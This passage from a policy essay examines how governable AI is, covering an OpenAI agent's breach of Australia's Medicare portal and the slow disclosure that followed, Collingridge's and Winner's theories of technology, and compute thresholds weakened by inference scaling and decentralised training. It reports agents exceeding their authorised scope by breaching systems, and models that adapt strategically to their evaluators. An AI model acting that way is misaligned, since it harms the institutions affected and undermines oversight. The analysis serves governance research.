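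After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach, which its security team had documented by 12 August. For the next 29 days, OpenAI alone could decide whom to tell. It could tighten its own safeguards but couldn't repair the portal, while Services Australia, which could repair it, didn't know that anything was wrong.

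On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. This was 88 days after the breach, but only five days after OpenAI emailed the organisation that could correct the problem.

The agency rated the incident as low impact and briefed the responsible minister's advisers on 17 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. An aide texted that day to ask whether the agency had involved the institute, and it hadn't. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

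Officials also had to work with what OpenAI told them. The company said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's public statement of 29 September lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved. Services Australia was checking its own logs against the company's account, but for at least eight days the minister had a briefing that the later statement contradicted on this point.

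Bovens's conditions help show what was missing. The government couldn't observe the conduct until OpenAI reported it. It did have a forum for demanding a justification in the parliamentary inquiry that questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon apologised and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. The changes on OpenAI's side were its own promises, such as immediate notification in future.

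The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian. It will consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time, and it plans a new AI safety regulator. The proposed deadline suggests that OpenAI had no clear one in September, so its delay seems to result from too few rules. The nine-day delay inside government fits the inversion hypothesis somewhat better, though an underused inbox and a low impact rating would explain most of it.

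### Old failings and new ones

It is unclear how much of this has to do with AI. A company was slow to report a breach, an agency was slow to read its email, and the portal was a dated legacy system. Services Australia had similar problems before. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, auditors found that between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

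A worse failure began after parliament required officials in 2022 to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the employment department and Services Australia did not update their automated system, which unlawfully cancelled payments to 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Quality checks missed the error for more than two years. One reading is that AI merely exposes institutions that were already hard to govern. Rost partly agrees, and says staff shortages, late standards and trade secrets could trouble the regulator of any complex technology.

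The usual reply is that AI makes old failings worse through speed and gaps in expertise. The agent breached the portal in about an hour, before dawn, and OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs. A company running agents at that scale could produce incidents faster than an office that checks its inbox once a day can handle them. There was also a gap in expertise. Services Australia could test its own portal, but Australia's signals intelligence agency had to ask OpenAI for context on what the model had been doing, and officials scheduled a call with the company's San Francisco team for five days later.

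The objection is mostly right about the Medicare case. The longest avoidable delay came after people at OpenAI knew, and a legal deadline could shorten such a delay without advances in computer science. The reply is stronger where overseers can't assess what a company gives them. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that tests of an AI model can only show that it has a capability, not prove that it lacks one.

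Rost suspects that the difficulty depends less on how capable a system is than on whether it adapts to being overseen. A very capable protein-folding model should remain governable through disclosure, while a less capable system that responds strategically to its evaluators might not. Nobody has tested this either, but if it is right, developers' choice of what kind of system to build partly determines how large the gap in expertise becomes.

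## The argument that the way AI is developed decides how well it can be governed

Rost's suspicion concerns only systems that adapt to being overseen. Other writers make a broader claim, that developers settle much of a system's governability before any regulator sees it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. How well people can govern a technology depends on its properties, such as legibility (whether outsiders can follow what it does), reversibility (whether they can undo its effects) and the number of points at which someone can intervene.
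2. Developers' choices largely fix those properties.
3. The properties become costly to change once the technology is entrenched, meaning that other technologies, businesses and habits have come to depend on it.
4. Somebody can still choose differently before that happens.

If this is true, a government that waits for finished AI products before writing rules leaves the most important decision to the developers. It would do better to influence development through what it funds, buys and permits. The claim about entrenchment draws on decades of research into other technologies. The claim that somebody can still choose differently is much less certain, and the policy conclusion largely depends on it.

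### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge observed that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and are able to change the technology, and that both are rarely true at the same time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the harms were obvious, so much else depended on the car that, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

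This is the "dilemma of control". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers who cite it rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's book, which is mostly about how to respond to it. Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies that they could easily correct, whatever went wrong.

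On his account, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they correct it. He recommended keeping several technical options available and preferring systems in which an error makes little difference to the final result. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. For example, a plan to build many small power stations is easier to change than a plan to build a few huge ones, though it sacrifices economies of scale.

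Collingridge also identified warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He looked for them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Training a leading AI model shows most of these signs, although a training run takes weeks or months, which is short compared with building a nuclear power station.

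Developers control the part of the technology that is hard to change. Deployers have more flexibility in how they use a model, but they can easily lose it. The benefits agency could cancel its contract for a general agent in a day, provided it had kept enough caseworkers to process the claims.

### What a technology requires and what it merely suits

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), is the best-known defence of the idea that the design of a technology affects who holds power. It describes a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

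Nobody seems to have planned this. Agricultural researchers had worked for decades on problems that mattered to large agricultural businesses, and their machine reflected those priorities. The example supports the premise about developers' choices by showing that a design can shift power unintentionally. Winner adds that choices about a technology's design matter as well as the choice to adopt it. Engineers later fitted the harvesters with electronic sorters, which again changed the balance of wealth and power in California farming.

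He then considers a stronger claim, that some technologies are political by their nature, and separates two versions. A technology might *require* a certain political arrangement. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state with one must keep it under a rigid chain of command. Or a technology might be *strongly compatible* with an arrangement without requiring it. Advocates of solar power argued that it suited local democracy because communities could understand and run small installations themselves, but they didn't claim that it required democracy.

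If large, centrally trained AI models required concentrated control, society could not use laws to spread that control without giving up the models. If they are only compatible with concentrated control, laws and technical choices could help spread it.

The evidence suggests that large-scale AI is compatible with control by a few companies but does not require it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that such control would continue because only a few companies could afford the computing power and data. It cited an estimate of $20 million in computing costs for a single Google model. Costs have since grown, and so far the prediction has held up fairly well for the most capable models. But high cost is a practical barrier, and open-weight models and distillation already give others some of the same abilities.

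Even a real requirement can be narrower than it looks. Winner distinguishes conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. A company may need to coordinate a training run centrally, but that doesn't mean it must also decide how hospitals or benefits agencies use the resulting model. A requirement can also depend on circumstances. Winner accepts that a ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but notes that a ship in dock needs only a caretaker.

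He was also wary of people who believed they had found a naturally democratic technology. He thought the social effects of renewable energy would depend on the hardware and on the institutions people built to deliver it. The same caution applies to claims that a small, specialised or readable AI system is governable by nature.

### How much design settles

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, give institutions more weight than the four-premise argument does. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples, and all three work by reducing a complicated reality to manageable summaries, such as a price, a census category or a model's output. Each summary leaves something out, and people struggle over who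 gains and loses from the omission.

Their example is the Chinese bureaucracy. Senior officials have judged provincial administrators partly by economic growth, and the administrators have responded by manipulating the statistics. If senior officials switched to reports written by a language model, their subordinates could try to influence the documents the model uses. Farrell and Shalizi don't think anyone can say in advance which side would benefit. That would depend on the technology, how officials applied it and how everyone else responded.

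This seriously challenges the premise that governability depends on a technology's properties. Rost's cases of COMPAS and the FDA support the challenge, because legibility is of little use without access, and a regulator with enough power can sometimes manage without legibility.

Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless accept that design matters. It is practically impossible to know which parts of its input a large language model has filtered out, so an office that relies on such a model can't easily compensate for what is missing. They also expect small, cheap models to encourage a less centralised economy if they can do much of what large ones do.

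Another limit is that developers train statistical models to perform well on average, at the expense of unusual cases. A caseworker who meets a claimant whose income fits none of the usual categories may come to understand the rule better, but a trained classifier applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with a confidence score that is too high. An institution can send such claims to a person, but only if something flags them as unusual.

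Design and institutions therefore matter to different degrees for different properties. Legibility depends mostly on the developer. A benefits agency that buys an opaque model can't make it legible by writing a policy. According to the AI Now Institute, developers' decisions about data and design determine many of a model's most harmful later effects, including discrimination. But some illegibility comes from a company's decision to withhold information, which it could reverse without retraining the model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, for example, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety.

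The number of points at which someone can intervene depends much more on the deployer. Under Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, the same model can wait for approval before every step or work alone all day. Alex Engler, a policy researcher whose work the AI Now Institute cites, argued on similar grounds for regulating downstream users. He wrote that designing a general model well can't guarantee fairness in all its uses or settle whether a particular use should exist. The institute replied that developers and users should both have duties, of different kinds and at different stages, which seems right.

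### What people can't undo

Reversibility is harder to assign to either side. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) argues that a society stays governable by ensuring that no single point of failure can cause irreversible harm, rather than by preventing every error. The preprint is unreviewed and its proofs are thin, but it contains a useful calculation. If each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

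Suppose the benefits agency handles 36,000 claims a year, and one decision in 10,000 leads to an eviction that no later payment can undo. The chance of at least one such eviction in a year is about 97%. With 3,600 claims, it would be about 30%. An error rate that looks negligible for a single decision can therefore make harm almost certain over many decisions.

The formula applies equally to human caseworkers, so it doesn't show that AI is worse. It also assumes that errors are independent, which fits a model badly. If the model misreads one kind of tenancy agreement, it will probably misread every agreement of that kind. For the same average error rate, this makes a year without any mistaken evictions more likely, but a year that has them could have dozens.

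Shu and Wei propose that an AI system shouldn't have authority over irreversible decisions, direct control of critical resources, or the power to expand its own capacity without outside approval. A deployer could, in principle, impose all three limits on a finished model. For instance, the agency could require a caseworker to approve any refusal that puts a tenancy at risk. This weakens the claim that development determines reversibility, although a developer can make the limits easier or harder to enforce.

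### What becomes entrenched

According to Winner, people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, much as a country's founding laws constrain later governments.

Collingridge's argument can apply to AI even though developers keep releasing new models and customers can switch suppliers. He was concerned with what comes to depend on a technology, and that can stay the same while the models change. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, for example, is committed to automation whichever model it uses. Switching agents may also do little to change the underlying approach, because most agents run on the same few families of models.

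Collingridge also described a process in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast high growth in demand, partly because they feared a shortage more than a surplus, and expanded the existing kind of supply to match. Consumers then adjusted to the extra supply by using more energy, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Genus and Stirling explain that this made expanding the centralised system look safer than investing in smaller plants or energy efficiency. Data centre construction could follow the same pattern if companies build for expected demand and then find uses for the capacity, though this is conjecture. An approach could become entrenched in this way without a fair comparison ever showing that it was better than the alternatives.

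The evidence for entrenchment is therefore reasonably good, at least for workflows and investment. But faster entrenchment is a problem for the argument as a whole, because it leaves people less time to choose another technology.

### Whether anyone can tell in time

Collingridge's dilemma is also a problem for those who use it to argue for early action. If nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology, then early decisions about how to build AI can't reliably be based on which approach will prove governable.

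Collingridge's answer was that people could judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. Croy disagrees, because a system's corrigibility depends partly on the cost of monitoring it, the cost of errors and the time it takes to correct them, all of which depend on the surroundings. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to look for it. The benefits agency has a milder form of this problem. It can see that a points formula fits on one page, but it can't tell how much it will cost to find wrong refusals until it knows which claimants appeal.

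This makes it hard to decide how much to spend on corrigibility. A developer can't spend its entire budget on detecting errors, and the errors might turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy adds that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon, the search for a treatment for AIDS, or the rush to be first to market. Many AI companies would describe their own position in roughly the last of these ways.

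Croy still sees some value in choosing early, because ignorance comes in degrees and a technology is rarely new in every respect. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone could have predicted those of the petrol car in 1908. AI agents in 2026 are probably closer to the electric car, because organisations already have experience with automated decisions, software suppliers and large databases. When knowledge is scarce, Croy recommends pursuing several different approaches, including some corrigible ones, and narrowing the set as evidence arrives.

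His advice is more defensible than telling everyone to adopt whichever paradigm looks most governable today. It also costs money, because someone has to fund approaches that may never succeed commercially. Pilots can produce only some of the missing evidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic processes. A pilot in one benefits office could show that caseworkers approve everything the system suggests, but not what happens when hundreds of offices depend on the same supplier.

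### Competition and the order of invention

Even a developer that knew which approach was more governable might not choose it. The developer would have to spend more money or time, or accept worse performance, while most of the benefit would go to other people. If its competitors didn't do the same, it could lose customers and investors to them, and the less governable approach would spread anyway.

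Collingridge counted competition, whether between companies, countries or regional blocs, among the main obstacles to correcting a technology. Genus and Stirling describe how competition narrows the options and dulls the critical judgement of influential people. Competitors come to see one technology as the future, try to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. This resembles Belova and colleagues' account of an industry intent on scaling a single generalist model.

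Differential technological development is an attempt to get around the problem by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that societies should try to delay harmful technologies where they can and accelerate protective ones. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), partly because it may be possible to speed up a protective technology even when nobody can prevent a dangerous one.

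Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the speed of progress. Physical limits must eventually cause economic growth to level off, so faster growth now makes little difference to the distant future. The order could matter permanently if one technology causes a catastrophe before protection against it exists.

For AI, a government might pay for better monitoring tools or for research on readable models, so that they are ready before more autonomous agents become widespread. This approach is attractive because a public funder or a large customer can act even if every developer keeps racing.

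But whoever chooses which technologies to accelerate must know which ones are protective, and, as Collingridge argued, a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. Some protective technologies also encourage wider use of AI. For example, a method that keeps agents within their permissions makes them safer, but it also makes companies more willing to give them important work. A protective tool also has no effect until developers adopt it. If it slows their products down, competition will discourage them from using it, so the strategy works best for protections that burden developers little or that the law requires.

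### Two decisions in 2026

Two recent decisions by AI companies offer some evidence about how strong competitive pressure is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. A rewritten version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

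This is good evidence that competition affects what a developer will promise. Anthropic made its willingness to stop depend on how far ahead it is. A pause by a company without a clear lead might let someone else build the same model first. But the change doesn't show that competition was the only motive, or how Anthropic would have acted under the old pledge, since a company can break a voluntary promise when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. And the pledge was about whether to continue development, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would build a different kind of system.

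In September, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Competition evidently doesn't always stop a company in a close race from holding back a product that behaves badly.

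However, this fault was unusually easy to take seriously. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for agents that had done so. Australia's prime minister had announced the Medicare breach only days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Commercial interest, reputation and safety all favoured delay, so the case can't show which was decisive. It also can't show that OpenAI would withhold a model that behaved well in tests but that nobody could understand, since customers might not object to that. The delay may also have done little harm to OpenAI's business, as TecAdmin lists a new OpenAI flagship among the November releases, though the listing doesn't establish whether the company had fixed the fault or set the model aside.

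The timing fits Collingridge's account. OpenAI found the problem after it had trained the model, when it could only release the model, repair it or hold it back. Holding back a release is a real form of control, and OpenAI used it before the public could depend on the model, but after it had chosen how to build the system.

The two decisions are compatible, since a company can refuse to bind itself in advance and still withhold a product that misbehaves. Neither shows a developer accepting a competitive loss to build something more governable, which is the example the four-premise argument most needs. Public funders, large customers and legislators are therefore more plausible candidates for choosing the more governable approach. Funders and customers don't have to outcompete other developers, and a law can impose the same burden on every competitor it covers. The benefits agency can't change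 how a leading company trains its models, but it can refuse to buy a system it couldn't correct or replace.

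## Computing power as a means of control, and what weakens it

A law can impose the same burden on every developer, but lawmakers need something they can measure and restrict. Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to see from outside the company building it. Chips are easier to see because a leading developer needs enough of them to fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town. Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to monitor and steer AI development.

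Large-scale training therefore has an unexpected advantage. It produces opaque models, but few organisations can afford it, and outsiders can work out roughly who they are. This makes the industry easier to govern, though not any particular system in use. A limit on training runs could help a government find out who is building a dangerous model and stop them before anyone uses it, but it wouldn't help the benefits agency find out why its agent refused a claim.

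### Four properties

The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Parts of it are out of date, because data centres have grown and the US government has revoked the main American rule it describes. It mainly argues that compute has four properties that make it practical to regulate.

Compute is detectable because AI supercomputers are large. At the time, one had tens of thousands of chips and used up to dozens of megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of US households. Satellite images show most buildings of that size. They don't show what the chips are doing, so a regulator would still need the owner to report which jobs were AI training.

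Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone who wants to train a model must own chips or rent them from a cloud company, which can refuse. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Any number of people can also use a published algorithm at the same time, while a chip doing one person's work is unavailable to others.

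People can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs, but they have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Compute also comes from a concentrated industry. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre chips.

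The paper rates compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

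These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the last column explains much of the case for regulating development. Training a leading model takes a supercomputer, while running one copy might take only a few dozen chips. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, a regulator has little hope of finding every copy.

Control over compute matters only because compute substantially affects what a model can do. The computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. Chips became cheaper much more slowly, so the growth came mostly from developers buying more of them. Developers bought more because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall fairly predictably as its size, data and training computation increase.

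The case for compute governance depends on training computation being a good guide to capability and on governments being able to see and block large training runs. Either condition could fail without the other. Extra computation at the time of use could make a model more capable than its training computation suggests. Large runs would be harder to see and block if developers could spread them over many small sites.

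### How a threshold uses them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal or voluntary duties apply. The main example is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51* (official text, AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model falls into the "systemic risk" category, and its provider must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

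The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this is feasible because developers reserve chips well before a large run and so can forecast the total computing power it will use. The finished model's abilities would be much harder to forecast.

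The threshold relies on compute being quantifiable, and compute's other properties help people enforce it. Suppose a chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second. A thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about 12. If a company rented ten thousand of them for three months and declared a run of 10^24 FLOP, a regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. The regulator could get the rental records from a small number of cloud companies, which could also cut off a customer that broke the rules.

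The 10^25 figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Providers can contest it by showing that their model's capabilities don't present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the figure when technical progress makes this necessary.

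In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office has limited staff and can't evaluate every general-purpose model, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine. A threshold is an easy first filter, though most of its defenders accept that it is crude.

The American thresholds have been less stable. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that combines the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a company revenue test.

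### A model that thinks for longer

A threshold on training compute assumes that a model's capabilities are largely fixed when training ends. Reasoning models weaken this assumption, because the same weights can give better answers with more inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes extra inference at deployment, when a customer uses the model, from extra inference during training, when the developer uses it to build a better model.

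For deployment, he says that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using about 3.2 to 10 times as much pretraining compute.

With ten times the usual inference, a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP (half the EU threshold) would perform like one trained with between 1.6×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP. A two- to fourfold increase in inference would be enough to match a model at the threshold. But the Act counts computation used for training, so the presumption still wouldn't apply.

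Ord takes the rate from Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). Both papers came before the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in late 2024, so the rate could easily have been out of date.

A newer estimate is similar. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results for models with different amounts of training. On a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 if it generated more text while reasoning. He estimates that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training compute, and the example model would perform like one trained with 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

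This estimate is rough. He reports that the smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of words) and the larger one 111,300, which is a 14-fold difference, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. On those figures, tenfold inference would be worth about a sevenfold increase in training. The post is one researcher's fellowship project and relies on outside estimates of how much computation closed models used, and the tests lean heavily towards science and mathematics. Still, both figures fall within Ord's range and put the example model well over the threshold.

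The two disagree more about how far inference can substitute for training. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference. The point at which scores level off has generally risen over time. So modest evasion of the threshold looks realistic now, but there is little support for a thousandfold jump.

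The exchange rate between inference and training computation also varies by task, so no single number can convert one into the other for every use. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one of which took nine times as much computation to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

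Some effects of inference scaling help regulators. If every answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model, so its immediate impact is smaller. Stealing the weights also becomes less attractive, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. But that cost does little to deter a thief who wants only a few very good answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical weapon.

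Ord first expected rapid scaling at deployment to "derail" governance by training thresholds. In the later version of his paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he expects it to complicate the strategy instead. He says governments needn't necessarily abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. The newer data mostly support this softer conclusion.

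### Inference inside the laboratory

Extra inference during training raises a different problem. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train a new model to produce similar answers directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

Training a network on the results of its own search has worked for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with an untrained network. The network guided a search through possible moves, which made it play much better than it could without the search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and used the improved network to guide the next search. After 72 hours of training, the system won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played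 at a professional level even without search.

Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good answers from bad ones. This is also easy in mathematics and programming, but not in most office work. Ord said in 2025 that he had not seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models, and he thinks it could stall for several reasons.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions are improving for a cycle in which AI models generate training material for later models. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than would give the best result for their training budget, and smaller models are cheaper to run. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index is falling about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging his data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. This suggests that generating training material is becoming cheap,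 but it doesn't show that anyone has completed this cycle.

The EU threshold is better suited to this case because inference during training counts as training computation. But the duties Ord discusses apply when a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer could improve a model internally for months without any outsider knowing how capable it had become. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was running on a model for internal use, so a model can pose a risk without being publicly released. Ord proposes making companies disclose the capabilities of their current systems and their plans for improving them.

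### If pretraining stops paying

Caputo is concerned with the structure of the industry. His "pretraining frontier" is the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. In early 2025 he thought they might be near it, mainly because they were running short of good data. Companies were reportedly already having trouble, even though leading models used around 15 trillion tokens and one estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion.

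If larger pretraining runs stop yielding much improvement, the leading companies would need fewer of the chips best suited to them. Chips would also continue to improve, so the cost of reaching the frontier would fall. More companies could then get there, and each might try a different way of going further. Regulators would no longer have just a few large companies to watch, and they could no longer predict what those companies will produce by measuring their computing power. Restrictions on chip exports would lose their purpose if better data or algorithms became the main source of progress.

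Caputo also says that the companies with the most computing power might keep their advantage, because inference takes chips too and developers can use chips to generate synthetic data.

This second possibility has held up better so far. The largest training runs have probably grown to more than ten times the EU threshold, and most agents still depend on the same few families of models. Some of the growth came from outside pretraining. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4. Pretraining may well have become less important, but this has not yet brought many newcomers to the top of the industry.

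### What a single test misses

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three problems with rules that regulate only the trained model.

In the worked example, a model below the threshold performs like one above it, a problem called "threshold decoupling". Caparelli Piochi's real case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its training took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A threshold can therefore miss a model comparable to the leaders. How much of R1's performance came from longer reasoning is unclear from this case, because DeepSeek may also have trained the model more efficiently.

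"Evaluation staleness" means that the results of a safety test run with one reasoning budget don't apply to the same model with a larger one. Suppose the benefits agency lets its agent reason ten times longer about claims with contradictory documents. The developer's tests at the normal setting would then apply to the agent's work on easy claims but not on hard ones. Caparelli Piochi cites evidence that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings.

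"Reasoning opacity" is the difficulty of auditing reasoning that a company hides, or that doesn't reflect what actually produced the answer.

Agents further weaken computing power as a means of control. One task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own reasoning, and testing a single call won't show what happens when the agent combines them with web searches and other tools. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a cybersecurity agent whose underlying model passes its safety tests. Once the agent can run code and look up newly published software flaws, it can search for weaknesses and try attacks repeatedly. A compute threshold would treat the model the same with or without these tools.

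### Training in many places

Inference scaling weakens the link between training and capability, and the location of training affects whether governments can control it at all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute their own computers and no central body is in charge. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents, is an example, although no project had removed central coordination entirely by mid-2025.

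Both are hard because ordinary training depends on fast communication between chips. Thousands of chips update their shared weights several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A signal between distant data centres often takes 20 milliseconds or more, and an internet connection carries far less data than the cables inside a building.

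Low-communication methods reduce the problem by letting each site work alone for longer. Every site gets a full copy of the model and a share of the data. It updates its copy many times before the sites combine their changes and start again from a common version. This can reduce communication by up to a factor of 500. The computers training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Distributed training mostly helps the largest companies, which struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. This changes little for a regulator, because the sites are still enormous and a single company is responsible for them. Decentralised training has no such company,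 and it makes four things harder to prevent or control.

A developer could use **compute structuring**, splitting a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Ten providers with a thousand chips each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, while each saw only 10^24. EU law would still apply, because its threshold counts cumulative computation, but the run might go unnoticed. Cloud companies could look for customers whose machines exchange large amounts of data with machines elsewhere. To do this well, they would have to share information with their competitors, and a developer that synchronised its machines rarely and at irregular intervals would be hard to spot.

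Capable models could spread further if groups that can't afford a data centre pooled their chips to build them. Kryś and colleagues think post-training is particularly suitable for this because it needs less communication. Contributors could also train separate specialist models instead of sharing one run. This route would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so.

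A group of small sites is harder to identify from satellite images or electricity bills than an AI supercomputer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a preprint, warns that leading training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites research suggesting that limits on high-speed networking equipment are becoming less effective, since large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

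In a true peer-to-peer network, each computer deals directly with others. If one drops out, the rest reorganise and continue, and a replacement can get its instructions from its peers. This makes the network reliable but also means nobody can turn it off. A government could order every participant to stop, but it would have to find them first, and many would probably be abroad.

### How large decentralised runs are

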